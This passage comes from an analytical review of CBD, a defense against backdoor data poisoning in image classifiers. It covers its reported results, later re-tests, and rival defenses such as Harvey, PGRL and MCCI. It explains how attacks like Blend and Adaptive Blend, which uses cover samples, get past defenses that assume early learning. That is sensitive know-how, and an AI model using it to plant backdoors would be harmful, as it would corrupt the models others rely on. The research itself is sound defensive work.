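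Still, four quite different defenses all ended up between 4.7 and 5.4 percent, which is odd. Perhaps much of the remaining ASR does not come from a backdoor. The target class on GTSRB is a speed limit sign, and a network trained on clean data might also mistake some other rippled signs for it. Testing a clean-trained network on rippled images would settle this, but the table doesn't include that test. Its row for unpoisoned data lists an ASR of 0 for every method, apparently because no trigger was involved.

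### Other poisoning rates and networks

Zhang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks. CBD's ASR was:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| 20% | 1.16 | 1.57 | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 2.31 | 8.14 | 8.75 |

Without a defense, every attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97 percent. At 50 percent poisoning, Li and colleagues reported ASRs with ABL of 4.98 percent for BadNets and 27.28 percent for Blend, so CBD's figures are clearly better.

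At 50 percent poisoning, CBD's clean accuracy was 78.88 percent under BadNets, close to the undefended network's 79.45 percent. Under Blend it was 85.56 percent, 16 points above the undefended network and only 2 points below CBD's result at 10 percent poisoning. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why CBD recovers so much more accuracy under Blend than under BadNets.

The results at 1 percent are encouraging, because Li and colleagues found that networks learn a trigger more slowly at lower poisoning rates, which should make the early-learning assumption less reliable. But 1 percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and Li and colleagues also report that the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100. Zhang and colleagues did not test CBD at such low rates, where f_B has the fewest poisoned images to learn from.

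CBD also worked with two other networks on CIFAR-10. Against the same four attacks, its ASR was 0.95 to 2.54 percent with WideResNet-40-1, a deeper version of the main network, and 0.89 to 3.80 percent with T2T-ViT, a transformer rather than a mainly convolutional network. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended network's in every case.

### Cost

In the main timing table, which covers four attacks on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, CBD took 11 to 17 percent longer than ordinary training. An increase this small is plausible because f_B trains for only a few epochs and the discriminator is a small two-layer network. DBD took 358 percent longer, largely because of its long stage of training without labels. NAD took slightly less time than CBD, but it needs clean data.

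These timings seem to cover a single training run with the settings already chosen. Trying all nine combinations with five-fold cross-validation would take another 45 runs, each on four fifths of the data, so repeating the whole search would add far more than 17 percent to the training time.

### An attacker who anticipates CBD

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense. CBD is obviously vulnerable if f_B doesn't learn the trigger, so Zhang and colleagues tried slightly altering the poisoned images to make a network learn them more slowly. Their attacker has the entire clean dataset and may know the network's architecture.

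The attack did not defeat CBD. With CBD, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.31 percent for BadNets, 3.77 percent for Trojan, 2.57 percent for Blend and 5.19 percent for WaNet, compared with 97 percent or more without a defense. All four rates were higher than in the main experiment, where BadNets had 1.06 percent.

Zhang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the alterations do not transfer to the defender's network. The attacker tunes them to one network while it is training, and the defender starts from new random weights. Their plots show slower learning of the poisoned images, but only in the attacker's network.

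If that explanation is right, f_B probably learned the altered images almost as quickly as ordinary poisoned ones. In that case, the attack didn't make f_B miss the trigger, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when it does. A stronger test would first confirm that a newly initialised network learns the poisoned images slowly, and then measure CBD's ASR on them. The experiment also didn't include an attack designed against the image weights or the discriminator.

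## Have CBD's results held up in later tests?

Later tests reproduced CBD's low attack success rates for some attacks, but CBD failed badly against others, even with the same datasets, network and poisoning rate as the original experiments. Two groups proposing rival defenses tested CBD against standard attacks. Hu and colleagues, and Zhao and Wressnegger in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), poisoned 10 percent of the training images, as Zhang and colleagues had done. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5 percent and repeated each experiment with several random seeds.

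The table shows CBD's ASR on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last column shows the average drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, over all attacks in each test.

| Test | Network | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025 | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | 1.06 | 85.12 | 2.00 | 1.04 | 3.8 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025 | ResNet-18 | 10% | 1.48 | 5.77 | 32.73 | 69.10 | 3.8 |
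| Hu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10% | 2.44 | 97.04 | 60.27 | – | 10.5 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026 | ResNet-18 | 5% | 20.15 | 47.21 | 48.19 | 8.40 | 4.0 |

In the original experiments, CBD kept all four attacks below 5 percent and had no accuracy cost on average.

### Results at the original poisoning rate

The first row comes closest to a replication. CBD held the success rate of five of six attacks to 2 percent or less, including Trojan and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, but failed against Blend. The other five results are good enough that a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failure.

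With ResNet-18, a larger network, CBD coped with Blend but not with WaNet or Dynamic. Zhao and Wressnegger print an average ASR of 16.41 percent for this network, although the six figures in their table average 18.5. (The printed averages would fit if they still included a seventh attack that the table omits.)

CBD did worse on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Its average ASR was 22.96 percent with WideResNet-16-1 and 31.63 percent with ResNet-18, compared with 1.82 percent in the original paper. The Blend attack succeeded 97 percent of the time on WideResNet-16-1, and the Dynamic attack succeeded 99 percent of the time on ResNet-18. Zhao and Wressnegger suggest that traffic signs are so easy to learn that the contrast between a backdoored and a clean network becomes unclear. CBD's backdoored network, f_B, would learn the signs along with the trigger, and its clean network, f_C, would then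 have to avoid features it needs.

CBD's best results were on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The attack success rate averaged 3.29 percent, and only the WaNet attack exceeded 1 percent. But clean accuracy fell from 57.02 to 50.86 percent.

Hu and colleagues also measured how often the model gives a triggered image its true label, which ASR does not measure. Against BadNets, the model trained with CBD labeled 75 percent of triggered images correctly, about the same as its accuracy on clean ones. Against ISSBA, an attack that uses a neural network to hide a different faint pattern in each image, the ASR was only 14 percent, but the model labeled only 15.5 percent correctly. It must have given roughly 70 percent a wrong label other than the attacker's target, so the trigger still caused widespread errors.

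### Success and failure from run to run

The 2026 test covered eight attacks, each run five times on CIFAR-10. CBD's average attack success rate (ASR) was 43.94 percent, the highest of the six defenses tested, but the variation between runs is more informative than this average.

Against BadNets, the simplest attack, Zhao and Wressnegger report an ASR of 20.15 ± 42.28 percent, where the second number is the standard deviation. These figures fit four runs in which CBD worked and one in which it failed almost completely. If four runs had an ASR of a and one had an ASR of b, the mean is (4a + b)/5 and the sample standard deviation is (b − a)/√5, which gives a ≈ 1.2 and b ≈ 95.8. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't list the individual runs, but any five percentages with this mean and standard deviation must include one between 91 and 96 and four below 10.

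The same calculation works for several other results:

- Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack (14.71 ± 32.90) fits four runs at about 0 percent and one at about 74.
- ISSBA (83.08 ± 34.68) fits four runs at about 99 percent and one at about 21.
- BadNets on GTSRB (80.31 ± 43.98) fits four runs at almost 100 percent and one at about 2.

Someone who trains with CBD once gets either a well-protected model or a thoroughly backdoored one, and can't easily tell which without knowing the trigger. An average ASR of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that the trigger works on one image in five in a typical CBD model. The results may split this way because CBD's image weights can't make f_C unlearn a trigger that it learns early.

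Changes to the network, poisoning rate or settings seem more likely than luck in the original tests to explain why CBD was less reliable later. Zhang and colleagues report no variation across seeds, so their results may not show occasional failures. But if one run in five had failed in their set-up, all 16 of their main results would have come out well only about 3 percent of the time (0.8¹⁶).

### The cost when nothing is poisoned

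On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, CBD lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in the original experiments and by 1.7 points in Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 test. They found much larger losses on two other datasets. Accuracy with CBD was 80.54 percent on GTSRB, compared with 98.36 percent for ordinary training, and 51.00 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 62.22 percent.

The GTSRB result fits the idea that f_B learns easy classes too quickly. That explanation is less convincing for Tiny-ImageNet, because a network can't learn much about 200 classes in a few epochs. Default settings chosen for smaller datasets may be part of the cause, since two older defenses also did poorly there. DBD lost 10 points and ABL lost 25.

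The low running time did hold up. In the 2025 test, CBD took 12 to 15 percent longer than ordinary training, in line with the original figures.

### When the network doesn't learn the trigger first

CBD depends on f_B learning poisoned images before clean ones. Guo and colleagues tested two ways of preventing this: using very few poisoned images, and adding cover samples, which are images that have the trigger but keep their true label. If some patched ships are labelled "dog" and others "ship", the patch no longer predicts the label reliably, and the network takes longer to learn to associate it with "dog".

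In a later test, CBD and four other defenses based on early learning stopped both a patch attack and a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at 5 percent poisoning. At 0.3 percent, or 150 images, four of the five did much worse. The exception was a method that also uses some clean images. All five failed at both rates against Adaptive Blend, a version of Blend with cover samples.

The detection results for ABL show the assumption itself failing. In this test, ABL isolated the 5 percent of training images with the lowest loss after 10 epochs. When 5 percent of the training images were poisoned, the isolated set included 95 percent of the images with the patch. When 0.3 percent were poisoned, it included only 2 percent of them, less than the 5 percent expected from random selection. With Adaptive Blend, it included almost none at either poisoning rate.

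The patch is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' argument that attackers can't easily exploit this. With 150 poisoned images and no defense, the attack still succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the network evidently learned the patch, though not first.

For CBD, this means that f_B misses the trigger and the image weights give no protection. The 2026 test's CIFAR-10 results support this explanation. CBD's ASR against Adaptive Blend was 60.36 percent, and the standard deviation of 7.91 points suggests that it failed in every run. DBD, which doesn't assume early learning, had an ASR of 6.06 percent. On GTSRB, however, DBD's ASR against the same attack was 80.29 percent and ABL's was 0.22 percent, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

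The re-tests used WaNet's noise mode, in which additional images get random warps but keep their true labels. These images are similar to cover samples and may contribute to CBD's trouble with WaNet. They can't be the only cause, though, because CBD worked well against the same attack with WideResNet-16-1.

Slow learning also does not explain CBD's failures against ordinary Blend at 10 percent poisoning, because Li and colleagues found that networks learn the Blend trigger within two epochs.

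### How much weight the re-tests deserve

Researchers presenting their own defenses ran all of these tests, and they had more reason to get good results from their own methods than from CBD. The same pair of researchers ran two of the tests.

The choice of settings may have hurt CBD's results. Zhao and Wressnegger tried several training lengths for f_B and kept the result with the highest clean accuracy. This selection rule could favour an f_B that interferes little with f_C and so gives little protection. In the 2025 test, they chose ABL's main setting by how well it stopped the attack, which a real defender could not measure, so their comparison with ABL is unfair to CBD. But Hu and colleagues trained f_B for a fixed 5 epochs using the official code, and CBD's ASR against Blend was still 97 percent, so the selection rule can't explain every failure.

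The two tests by Zhao and Wressnegger also disagree. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CBD's ASR against Dynamic was 69.10 percent in 2025 and 8.40 percent in 2026, even though the lower poisoning rate in 2026 should have made f_B's task harder. DBD's ASR against Blend fell from 99.91 to 7.25 percent. The 2026 figures vary by only about 3 points between runs, so random seeds are unlikely to explain such gaps unless the 2025 runs were very unusual. Hu and colleagues report another conflicting result, an ASR of 0.3 percent for CBD against Blend on GTSRB, but several figures in that table recur in other columns, which looks like a copying error.

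Individual numbers are therefore not very reliable. There is better evidence that CBD fails against Blend, because both groups found this on CIFAR-10 and it happened with two different networks. The evidence that CBD fails against Adaptive Blend is also better, because Guo and colleagues found this separately from Zhao and Wressnegger.

### Harvey: a stronger backdoored network

Harvey, the defense that Zhao and Wressnegger introduced in 2025, keeps CBD's idea of training a backdoored network on purpose. It drops the independence penalty and the image weights, and uses the backdoored network to remove poisoned images from the dataset. It has four stages:

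1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs, and treat the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. Train a new network on the suspects, then raise its loss on the presumed clean images that it classifies correctly. Divide the whole dataset again using this network, and continue with the lower-loss half of the new suspects. Repeat for 20 rounds.
3. By now the suspects include many clean images of the target class. Use the network from the first round, which still knows something about the real classes, to recover them.
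4. Discard the remaining suspects and train a final network normally on everything else.

CBD relies on early stopping, whereas Harvey makes its network forget the real classes. Harvey divides the dataset using the loss C(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to an image's label and C is a constant. Images are suspect if their loss is below C/2, meaning p is above one half.

Zhao and Wressnegger credit this loss with separating the images better than cross-entropy does. But both losses fall as p rises, so they rank images in the same order, and only the cut-off differs. Their comparison used a cut-off of 5 for cross-entropy, which marks any image with p above 0.7 percent as suspect. This version unsurprisingly threw out too many clean images and lost accuracy.

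In the 2025 test, Harvey kept ASR below 2 percent for every attack, and its clean accuracy was usually within about a point of the undefended network's. Training with Harvey took about 80 percent longer than ordinary training, which makes it considerably slower than CBD.

Harvey still works only if poisoned images are among the easier ones at the start, and it did less well in the 2026 test. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 15.32 percent, much better than CBD's 43.94 percent, but Adaptive Blend still succeeded 75.42 percent of the time. On GTSRB, Adaptive Blend reached 96.66 percent, and an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger reached 99.83 percent.

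### Coreset selection and PGRL

Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 method tries to find useful clean images rather than all the poisoned ones. After 10 warm-up epochs, it trains the network on the whole dataset for 40 more and adds up the entropy of the network's predictions for each image. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, is low when the network is confident. In each of these 40 epochs, the method also trains the network to be less confident about images that already have high entropy, which widens the gap between them and the rest. It then trains a new network on the images with the highest totals, about 55 percent of CIFAR-10.

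Zhao and Wressnegger's method had an average ASR of 1.84 percent on CIFAR-10, with almost the same accuracy as without a defense. Adaptive Blend was again the hardest attack to defend against, with an ASR of 5.71 percent. The method adds up uncertainty over many epochs, which probably makes it less dependent on what the network learns first. These results come from the method's inventors, who acknowledge that it has no theoretical foundation.

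Guo and colleagues built their defense, PGRL, to handle both quickly and slowly learned triggers. It first trains on a few verified clean images, then compares the features of each training image with theirs. PGRL leaves out images that look more like another class than their labelled one, which works when the network learns the real classes before the trigger. It unlearns images that lie far from the clean examples of their labelled class, which works when the network learns the trigger before the real classes. The ASR was below 2 percent in all their main tests. But PGRL needs about 10 clean images per class, so it solves an easier problem than CBD, which has none.

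### MCCI: using the causal graph differently

In MCCI, Hu and colleagues keep Zhang and colleagues' causal graph and try to supply the missing variable B. They represent B by the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how much of the image consists of gradual changes and how much of abrupt ones. Many triggers add abrupt changes that are rare in natural photographs.

A large network processes the image and a small one processes its spectrum. A final layer combines their outputs to predict the label, and all the parts train together on the poisoned data. After training, MCCI always gives the small network the spectrum of a clean image, regardless of which image the large network processes. If the small network has captured the trigger's influence on the label, the model should classify a ship image with the trigger patch as a ship.

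Hu and colleagues derive this design from the adjustment formula, which averages over poisoned and clean cases, but in the final step MCCI sets B to 0 instead. This is closer to what a defender wants, because the result no longer depends on how many images the attacker poisoned. In tests against BadNets at poisoning rates from 5 to 70 percent, MCCI's average ASR was about 1 or 2 percent.

MCCI also did much better than CBD in their main comparison on CIFAR-10. MCCI's average ASR was 3.10 to 3.37 percent, depending on how they chose the clean spectrum, compared with 30.49 percent for CBD. MCCI gave triggered images their true label 81 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for CBD.

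The approach still relies on triggers being easier to learn than real classes. Hu and colleagues make the spectrum network small so that it learns little besides the trigger, but nothing in the training objective ensures this. MCCI also needs at least one clean image to supply the spectrum, and it is vulnerable to triggers that leave little trace in the high frequencies. A smooth trigger that Hu and colleagues optimised for this purpose had an ASR of 99.34 percent. Fine-tuning the model on 25 clean images reduced the ASR to between 6 and 9 percent.
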